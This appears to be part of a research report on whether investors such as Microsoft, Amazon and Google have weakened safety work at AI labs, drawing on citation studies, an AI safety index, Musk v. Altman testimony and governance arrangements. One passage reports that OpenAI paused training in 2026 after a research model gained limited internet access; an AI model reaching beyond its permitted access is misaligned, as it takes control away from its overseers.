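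Gnewuch and Ruas report that the median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. Twelve percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups.

Those percentages exaggerate the gap. They match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A group's h-index is the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. Doubling a group by adding similar papers less than doubles its h-index, so the calculation favors small groups, and the company-funded group is by far the smallest. Gnewuch and Ruas also say that funding type accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but they misread a correlation of 0.133. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 2%.

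Company-funded papers cite other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, and company-funded research has been described as increasingly insular for this reason. But the tendency to cite papers from the same group is even stronger in the other two groups.

The study didn't separate safety papers from the rest, so it doesn't show that company money draws researchers away from safety. Companies may have funded scientists who were already prominent, and some of the most cited company papers introduce software that the whole field uses. The data also end before most of the large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

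### Evidence that only companies hold

Counts of papers leave out whatever a company decides not to publish. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that technology companies gather evidence of harm by running their products, while outsiders usually need permission to see it. Most of their examples come from social media. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children, including those using its virtual-reality headsets. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some of the data. Meta replied that any deletions of data would have been to protect children's privacy.

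Meta's founder controls the company, so if the employees are right, a company can avoid awkward research without any pressure from a dominant investor.

Outsiders who do get data often can't check it. Meta gave academics a dataset that lacked nearly half of the users whose political preferences were known, and they wrote several papers from it before anyone found the omission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no sign that the omission was deliberate. During a separate study of the 2020 US election, Meta used 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the published papers didn't disclose. An AI lab could similarly tighten its safeguards while outsiders were studying a model and relax them afterwards.

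AI labs may also be publishing less than they used to. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite a report that the lab might be withholding work for competitive reasons. A lab that withholds work could do more safety research while publishing less of it.

### Five labs side by side

The newest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded the companies using public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

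The index also includes a count of papers that might help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it to May 2026. They left out papers on hallucinations (false statements by a model), so the count is probably a closer measure of costly safety work than Strauss and colleagues' broader category.

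| Lab | Who has power over it | Overall grade (score) | Papers 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders and trust; dominant investors | C+ (2.66) | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit foundation; dominant investors | C (2.28) | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | Google, its owner | C (2.01) | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | Founder | D+ (1.32) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
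| xAI | Founder, through SpaceX | F (0.65) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two labs with dominant investors got the highest grades, and the two founder-controlled labs got the lowest. One would expect the opposite if dominant investors were the main obstacle to safety work.

The ranking is partly circular, however, because ownership affected the grades. One of the six areas is governance, where the experts considered legal structures such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Averaging the letter grades in the other five areas gives about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI, 2.0 for DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta and 0.5 for xAI. The order is the same, but OpenAI and DeepMind are almost level.

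The grades also depend heavily on openness. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and for the first time, xAI did not. The institute couldn't check most of the companies' statements and had to assume official reports were true. A secretive lab with good practices would therefore score badly.

The paper counts don't show safety research shrinking after large investments. OpenAI published two papers on the list in 2023, the year Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, and 12 the year after. Anthropic's count rose from seven in 2023 to 20 in 2025, while it received billions from Amazon and Google. DeepMind had the same owner throughout, and its count fell from 13 to nine.

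Anthropic also seems to devote a far larger share of its published work to safety than Google does. Google wrote about 15 times as many generative AI papers as Anthropic in Strauss and colleagues' sample, yet DeepMind has fewer papers than Anthropic on the institute's list. The two sources cover different years and count papers differently, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic may keep more of its other research secret, which would raise safety's share of its papers but not of its effort.

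### Weaker promises under every kind of owner

Labs with very different owners have weakened their safety promises in similar ways. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted experts' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Anthropic and OpenAI now take their competitors' actions into account. DeepMind committed in its first safety framework to pausing further work in some circumstances, said in the next version that it might, and makes no such commitment in the current one. For models at the highest level of risk, Meta replaced an instruction to stop development with "Develop with Mitigations".

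Competition explains this pattern better than investor pressure does, because it affects all four labs. Investors could still have added to the pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI, but the change is weak evidence of this because it also happened at Meta.

### Staff and money

Staff figures are scarce. The institute asked each company how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, "10+". Z.ai says that team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta named their safety teams but didn't give their size.

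The index has more information on what labs give to outside researchers. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an international fund for alignment research in February 2026, and a DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic funds a fellowship programme and offers researchers free use of its models, usually worth $1,000. The institute found no grant programme for outside safety research at Meta or xAI.

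These grants are small next to the labs' other spending. OpenAI's $7.5 million is less than the revenue Microsoft earned from OpenAI every two hours, on average, in the three months to September 2026. But a lab can give little to outsiders and still spend heavily on its own safety teams, so the grants are a poor guide to its total safety effort.

Outsiders can test finished models without seeing a lab's budget. In *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Whitehead (2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. But good behaviour also helps sell a model, so it is weak evidence of costly safety work.

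### Why the comparison can't isolate investors

Five labs are too few for a statistical test. If ownership had no effect on safety and every ranking were equally likely, the two labs with dominant investors would take the top two places one time in ten. That is the strongest possible result in their favour, and it would miss the usual 5% threshold.

The labs also differ in many ways besides their investors. Founders who care about safety may look for investors who will accept little formal control, as Amazon and Google did at Anthropic. The founders' views could therefore explain both the high grades and the choice of investors. xAI's low grade may come from its founder's priorities, in which case a dominant investor might have made the lab more careful or made no difference.

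DeepMind also faces commercial pressure, because Google has its own products to sell. Comparing it with Anthropic therefore means comparing two labs under different kinds of pressure. Another lab's record can't show whether Anthropic does less safety work than it would have done with different backers.

Paper counts can also mislead when a lab is growing fast. If a lab grows from 200 researchers, 20 of them working on safety, to 1,200 researchers, 60 of them on safety, it could publish three times as many safety papers even though safety's share of its researchers has halved from 10% to 5%. Paper counts also give a paper that took six months and thousands of chips the same weight as one that needed neither.

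### Data that would help

The most useful figure would be the share of computing power that each lab gives to costly safety work, before and after a major investment. OpenAI promised in 2023 to reserve a share of its computing power for alignment research, so labs can evidently define such a figure. The share should cover only chips used for research and training, because a lab that wins more customers needs more chips to serve them. Counting those chips would reduce safety's share of the total even if the lab's research priorities stayed the same.

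A comparison lab would help separate the investment's effect from changes across the industry. If safety's share fell from 10% to 6% at a lab that took a large investment, and from 9% to 7% at a similar lab that didn't, the investment might account for two of the four percentage points. This assumes the labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is hard to defend for any pair of frontier labs. Several years of figures from before the investment would at least show whether their shares had been changing by similar amounts.

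The number of chips available for safety research matters as well as the share. If the first lab's research chips increased from 10,000 to 100,000, safety researchers would have gone from 1,000 chips to 6,000 even though their share fell. Whether that change counts as a decline depends on how much more safety work larger models need.

Labs might rather show such figures to an auditor than publish them. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). An auditor with access to computing records could report each year what share of a lab's computing went to safety research, without revealing the experiments themselves. Auditors could also keep a register of the safety studies a lab starts and drops, much as Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest for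 technology companies' research in general.

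## Case histories of investor interests and safety decisions at AI labs

Labs don't publish how much computing power they give to costly safety work, so the most direct evidence of investor influence comes from individual decisions. Judging whether an investor influenced a decision requires knowing what the investor wanted, what the lab changed, and whether anything else explains the change just as well.

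Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and Microsoft. He claimed they had abandoned the lab's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders and Microsoft. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. It made many internal emails and text messages public, and executives had to testify under oath. As GeekWire points out, the exhibits are a partial record that supports Musk's claims, and the witnesses had reputations to protect. Still, a text message from 2023 is better evidence of what Microsoft wanted then than anything the company has said since.

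### A revenue target before the next investment

In 2022 OpenAI hoped to get up to $10 billion more from Microsoft. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach that goal to keep Microsoft investing. He had told employees that the condition came from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its business with corporate customers.

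Holmstrom and Milgrom warn against tying a large reward to one easily measured result. The evidence of what Nadella and Scott said is second-hand, because Murati recorded Altman's account of it, and a chief executive who wants more sales has a reason to cite an investor. Altman also seems to have needed little persuading. In February 2021 he told Microsoft's executives that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

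In January 2023, Nadella asked Altman about a paid version of ChatGPT. Altman said OpenAI hoped to have it ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was best, and the subscription went on sale on 1 February. Altman was already in a hurry because a shortage of computing power had forced OpenAI to turn away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The launch would probably have happened at about the same time without Nadella's message.

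Neither exchange shows OpenAI cutting safety work. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the company shifted its focus from research towards commercial products while she was there. The revenue target could explain that shift, but so could the success of ChatGPT, which would have led almost any company to focus more on its customers.

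### The joint safety board and the Bing test in India

According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability levels that would trigger a pre-release review by their joint Deployment Safety Board. They set up the board's procedures in 2021, before any law required them, and used them on GPT-4.

Microsoft nevertheless tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Campbell testified that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology grew more powerful. Windows Central, retelling a Wall Street Journal report, says that one of OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test only from an employee, after a board meeting that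 Altman had attended.

Microsoft was fairly clearly motivated by competition with Google. Scott had written in 2019 that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. According to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, also based on the Journal's reporting, OpenAI urged Microsoft to move more slowly and warned that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft launched it anyway, then restricted its responses when it behaved oddly in public. Semafor reports that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company had thoroughly assessed the technology before release.

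In the Bing case, Microsoft's licence let it release a product while OpenAI was still urging caution, so it didn't have to change the lab's priorities. A lab's careful testing adds little safety if its investor can release the same model sooner.

OpenAI's own leaders also seem to have been lax about getting the joint board's approval. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one. Mira Murati testified that Altman was also untruthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman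 had released GPT-4 Turbo without that review.

These accounts make it hard to blame Microsoft alone for the board's weakness. The India test shows that Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, skipped a safety check, but not that it taught OpenAI to do the same.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit fired Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), one of them, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had prepared a report accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating a poor environment for developing safe artificial general intelligence. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board also worried about Altman's resistance to oversight and doubted that it could trust what he said.

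People close to the events disagreed about whether Altman's removal was a safety decision. According to Fortune (2023), Emmett Shear, who became interim chief executive that weekend, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. OpenAI's chief operating officer told employees much the same. But the dispute affected safety even if no particular model caused it, because directors can't stop an unsafe release if they can't rely on what they hear about safety reviews.

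Microsoft had no part in Altman's firing. By then it could place 20 of its employees at OpenAI and take part in major decisions affecting its commercial use of the technology, but it had no seat on the board. Murati, whom the directors had chosen as interim chief executive, warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Two days later, in an email published by Internal Tech Emails, Scott was still offering colleagues Microsoft's "best understanding of what was going on."

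By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., with RAI standing for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence". Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match the pay and shares that employees stood to lose. On Sunday night, Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. According to Courthouse News, he later testified that he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

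Fortune (2023) relayed a Forbes report, based on anonymous sources, that some other investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing resources. Withholding those resources would have been a very direct use of the lab's dependence on them. GeekWire's account of more than 200 court documents includes no such threat, and Microsoft may not have needed one after offering to hire everyone at the lab.

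OpenAI's staff applied at least as much pressure. Hundreds said they would leave for Microsoft, and Murati and two other senior executives pushed for the directors to resign and bring Altman back, according to Fortune (2023). Many employees owned shares in OpenAI, whose valuation of more than $80 billion seemed likely to collapse, according to TIME. The board reinstated Altman five days after firing him. Sutskever said he had changed his mind because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. Murati testified that, despite her complaints about Altman, she too had backed his return because the company was in danger of falling apart.

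Microsoft made it much safer for employees to threaten to resign. Few employers could have offered $25 billion, and a start-up couldn't have given the researchers thousands of chips the next week. The staff might still have won without Microsoft, since Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company to investors on the Friday night, and other AI companies would surely have hired many of the researchers. California Insider reports that Toner testified that Microsoft had played a critical, if indirect, role in shaping OpenAI's present form.

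Microsoft's influence is easier to trace in the choice of new directors. On 21 November Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates. Scott answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, according to GeekWire. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Neither joined the board, but Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella suggested, later did.

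Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Smith called Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, too risky, but Summers became a director. Nadella also pointed out that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore his suggestions, but the board was in a weak position to do so when Microsoft was offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested as directors had a background in safety. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from blowing up. Campbell testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the two who left. The board has since regained some safety expertise with the appointment of Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor whose research includes AI safety.

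The messages show that Microsoft helped choose the people who would oversee the lab, partly to keep out associates of its competitors. They don't show Microsoft asking for less safety work. The best evidence that the outcome mattered for safety work comes from a research team that Sutskever co-led.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another OpenAI researcher. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

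*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work and said it never got close to 20%. The team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely rejected its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

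OpenAI's promise could be read in several ways. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the promise could have meant 20,000 chips in each of the four years, 5,000 in each, or very few until the last year. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team which reading applied. Even the most generous reading would have given the team less than 7% of the company's computing once OpenAI had 300,000 chips. OpenAI could perhaps have defended a slow start if it had not closed the team in the first year.

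According to Kahn's sources, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team that the requests had been turned down, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. None of the sources described a request from Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier at the time, so chips were scarce partly because of the terms OpenAI had accepted. But Microsoft's cloud business had little to gain from the refusals. OpenAI's managers had a stronger reason to refuse, because they had more paying customers than they could serve.

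The dispute over Altman links Microsoft to the shortage less directly. Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after he returned, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If they are right, Microsoft weakened safety research by helping to restore Altman, whether or not anyone at the company intended this. One source disagreed and said the team had struggled to get chips from the beginning.

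Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that they would put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future models safe. Such testing helps sell products, so the change probably moved effort away from costly safety work, though a researcher could sincerely believe that testing teaches more. Later in 2024, OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence.

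OpenAI's leaders also hurried safety testing that spring. Three people told reporters that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o, which OpenAI was about to release. Before the testing began, the leaders had scheduled the launch for May and invited employees to a party to celebrate it, according to the Sun Journal. They may have been thinking of investors, but they may equally have been thinking of Google, whose products they were racing to beat.

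Campbell also agreed under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's lab, xAI. xAI has no dominant outside investor, so her answer is a small further reason to doubt that investors are the main cause of weak safety practices.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic risked losing a customer in an unusually public dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk.

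*Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) reports that the contract was worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. The label was a much bigger danger because Hegseth said that every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in any part of its business, and business customers supplied about 80% of the company's revenue.

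Amazon had interests on both sides of Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon. It was an owner and supplier of Anthropic, and it also sells cloud services to the government. Anthropic had been the first of the leading AI companies to work with classified information, which it did through a supply deal that ran via Amazon's cloud. When Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Hegseth, Anthropic came up and Jassy declined to take its side, according to two people cited in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026).

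Jassy's silence is weak evidence that he opposed Anthropic's limits. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said that Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. A trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia wrote to express concern about the threatened label, without naming Anthropic. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Jassy also discussed the dispute with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but what Jassy asked for is not publicly known.

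Other investors openly wanted the two sides to settle. Seven people told Reuters that investors had repeated their support for Anthropic while urging it to find a solution. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted its executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the administration. Some were annoyed with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". They wanted to prevent a ban on Claude among military contractors, which is different from asking Anthropic to give up its limits. Some thought Amodei could no longer give in, because doing so would alienate employees and the customers his stand had attracted.

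The six investors Mathews interviewed were divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but said the company had to be realistic about enemies with fewer scruples, and Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would help Anthropic overall, and said it had done the right thing even if the dispute did not help. Anthropic had roughly 270 investors besides the largest ones, and these six had little power over the company. Neither Mathews nor Reuters reports what Google wanted. Worker groups at Amazon and Google's parent company cited Anthropic's stand in a letter demanding more openness from their employers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

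Anthropic kept its limits and went to court after the government applied the label. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, though a California court had found a parallel label unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Anthropic was financially strong enough to resist. It had recently raised $30 billion, and its annualised revenue had grown from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks. Aghion and Bolton's model predicts that investors have less control over a company in that position, and Anthropic might have answered the same investors differently earlier, when it had less money. The refusal also hurt its business less than first seemed likely, because Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store.

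### Anthropic's dropped commitments to pause

In the same month, February 2026, Anthropic gave up a different safety commitment, its promise to pause development in some circumstances even if its rivals continued. Axios reported this and other retreats. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision in November when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe.

Anthropic's investors had an obvious interest in the change. They had just invested at a $380 billion valuation and expected a public share sale. A promise to stop while OpenAI and Google carried on could have cost them a great deal. But no evidence seems to have emerged that Amazon, Google or any other investor asked Anthropic to drop the promise.

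Competition and the founders' own beliefs explain the decision without any such request. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up with the most advanced labs, because it believed it had to train leading models to study their safety. A lab that believed this would see pausing alone as self-defeating. The similar retreats at Google DeepMind and Meta also point to competition.

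Amodei's later conduct gives some support to this explanation. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that he published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models only weeks before Anthropic filed for its share sale. A chief executive mainly worried about pleasing shareholders would probably have chosen another moment. However, publishing an essay is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development, and Amodei could have favoured a slowdown that included his rivals while guessing that investors would dislike one that didn't.

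### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped work on new models in 2026 while it depended on several large investors. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that training had resumed without a live internet connection.

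These pauses count as a sacrifice for safety because they delayed research and left scarce chips without their planned use. During the second pause, SoftBank still owed OpenAI $10 billion, which it paid on the day the pause ended. If SoftBank was already bound to pay, the pause put little at risk. Even so, a lab desperate to look fast to its investors might have kept training and dealt with the problem quietly.

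Nobody has reported that investors asked for the pauses or objected to them. They had limited reason to object, because OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. Stopping sales of a popular model for two months would be a much harder test. Still, the pauses show that a lab that depends heavily on outside money and computing power can interrupt its most valuable research.

### Investors who wanted more caution

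The closest known example of a dominant investor favouring more caution is Microsoft's part in creating the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft describes the board as a joint effort and doesn't say which company proposed it. Microsoft later ran the India test without waiting for the board, so it didn't always want the extra caution.

Some smaller investors have favoured caution. One who met Amodei in 2023, when Anthropic was raising $750 million, told Mathews that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Hable was willing to see Anthropic lose business over the Pentagon's demands. Neither is a dominant investor, and supporting a lab's decision is different from asking it to delay a product.

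Investors may have privately asked labs to be more careful. The public knows about Nadella's messages because Musk sued, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to look for messages in which Microsoft urged OpenAI to be careful. Anthropic's dealings with Amazon and Google have never gone through a comparable trial, so the lack of known requests from those two investors, for more caution or less, is weaker evidence than the lack of known requests for caution from Microsoft.

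### Verdicts

In the table, "documented steering" means that there is a record of what the investor wanted, the lab changed its conduct to match, and no other explanation fits clearly better. "Possible" means that the investor had a specific link to the change, but other explanations are at least as good. "The reverse" means that the investor favoured more caution.

| Case | What the investor wanted | What the lab did | Other explanations | Verdict |
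|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue target, 2022 | $100 million in revenue before Microsoft's next investment | Expanded sales | Altman also wanted to grow | Documented steering towards sales; effect on safety unknown |
| Joint safety board, 2021 | Reviews before release | Agreed to shared reviews | OpenAI may have proposed it | The reverse, but weak evidence |
| Bing test in India | A fast launch to compete with Google | Urged Microsoft to slow the Bing launch | Microsoft ran the test itself | None shown; the investor skipped the check |
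| Altman's return, 2023 | Stability, and no loss of staff to rivals | Reinstated Altman | Staff revolt; executives' pressure | Possible |
| Choice of new directors, 2023 | No one with ties to its competitors | Left out two people Microsoft opposed | Altman and the board made the final choice | Documented steering of the board; effect on safety possible |
| Promise of 20% of computing power | No known request | Refused the team's requests and closed it | Customer demand; Sutskever's departure | Possible, through Altman's return |
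| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | No known request | Hurried its safety tests | Launch date set by OpenAI's leaders | None shown |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | A settlement, for many investors | Kept its limits | – | None shown; the lab resisted |
| Anthropic's dropped pause commitments, 2026 | No known request | Made its policy depend on rivals' actions | Competition; founders' beliefs | None shown |
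| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | No known request | Stopped some training twice | Its own safety concerns | None shown; the lab paused despite its dependence |

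## Safeguards against investor control at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and how they held

Microsoft helped choose OpenAI's directors in 2023, although OpenAI's founders had set up the company so that no investor could control it. The founders of DeepMind and Anthropic also tried to limit their investors' power. The rules for amending such a safeguard matter as much as the safeguard itself, because an investor may be able to persuade or pressure whoever can change it.

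### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything above that. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the same multiple would have let Microsoft earn $1.3 trillion on its $13 billion investment.

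The cap gave investors little reason to be patient, because it affected only profits far above what they had made. Even at OpenAI's $730 billion valuation of February 2026, a 27% stake was worth about $197 billion, or 15 times the $13 billion Microsoft invested. An investor that far below the limit loses as much from a delayed release as an ordinary shareholder. The cap would mainly have discouraged reckless attempts to earn trillions, since investors would have kept nothing above the limit.

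OpenAI and its investors could agree to remove the cap, and in the October 2025 restructuring they replaced it with ordinary shares. SoftBank had made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring, so an investor's money helped end this safeguard, though OpenAI's managers wanted the change too.

### Nonprofit control and the attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit directors originally controlled the for-profit arm and had a legal duty to serve the charity's purpose. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, usually only a charity's directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce that duty. Musk, an early donor, lost his case against OpenAI before a federal jury on 18 May 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

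The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but when they used it in November 2023, staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the decision lasted five days. A year later OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control and giving it a "significant" stake in a public benefit corporation instead. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the restructuring, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Public officials with the power to sue seem to have protected the nonprofit's control better than its own directors did.

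*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the terms that followed in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all the commercial company's directors. A memorandum with California's attorney general also lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained a commitment that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh safety against profit.

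OpenAI made these commitments so that the attorneys general would not oppose the restructuring. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court if it breaks them, so the commitments have more force than a promise on a company website. But the officials would first have to learn of the breach. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

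Aprill also pointed out that many of the foundation's directors sit on the commercial company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

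For ordinary releases, an internal group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides. The committee therefore has to step in to stop a launch that the chief executive has approved. There is no public record of it doing so.

### The AGI clause

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The AGI clause was meant to stop Microsoft from gaining rights over such a system. The table is based on the companies' announcements, except for the 2023 terms, which the technology news site The Information reported in December 2024 and other outlets later described.

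| Date | What reaching AGI would change for Microsoft | Who decides whether OpenAI has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Its licence covers only earlier technology | OpenAI's nonprofit board |
| 2023 | The same, with an added financial test of about $100 billion in profits | The board, but Microsoft reportedly has a say on the financial test |
| October 2025 | It loses its share of revenue and its rights to confidential research, but keeps its rights to models and products until 2032 | A panel of independent experts |
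| April 2026 | Payments continue until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes, up to a total limit; the licence to models and products still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive | The answer no longer affects the payments |

The clause never required anyone to test a model before release. It may even have encouraged OpenAI to move faster, because reaching AGI would have freed it from some of its obligations to Microsoft. The financial test was a poor measure of danger, since a system could be very dangerous without earning $100 billion.

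OpenAI never declared that it had reached AGI, so nobody knows whether the original clause would have held up in a dispute. The clause still gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations, because Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's best technology and had reason to make concessions for firmer rights. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right to match other companies' offers to supply OpenAI with computing. This made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft at the time, but in exchange OpenAI lost a safeguard against Microsoft's future power.

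### DeepMind's ethics board and bid for autonomy

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google in 2014. Google never published the names of the board's members or any decision they made. Later accounts describe one early meeting, which Musk hosted at SpaceX in 2015. No outsider could enforce the promise, so Google could let the board lapse without announcing it.

DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for legal autonomy. Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. In April 2021, managers told staff that the talks were over. A board of mostly Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

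DeepMind had little bargaining power after its sale to Google. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. In Aghion and Bolton's model, founders without cash can't buy back control from an investor. DeepMind's founders had more bargaining power before the sale, when Google still needed their consent.

The founders had also said the sale terms barred military use of their technology. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, so he may have changed his mind rather than been overruled by Google.

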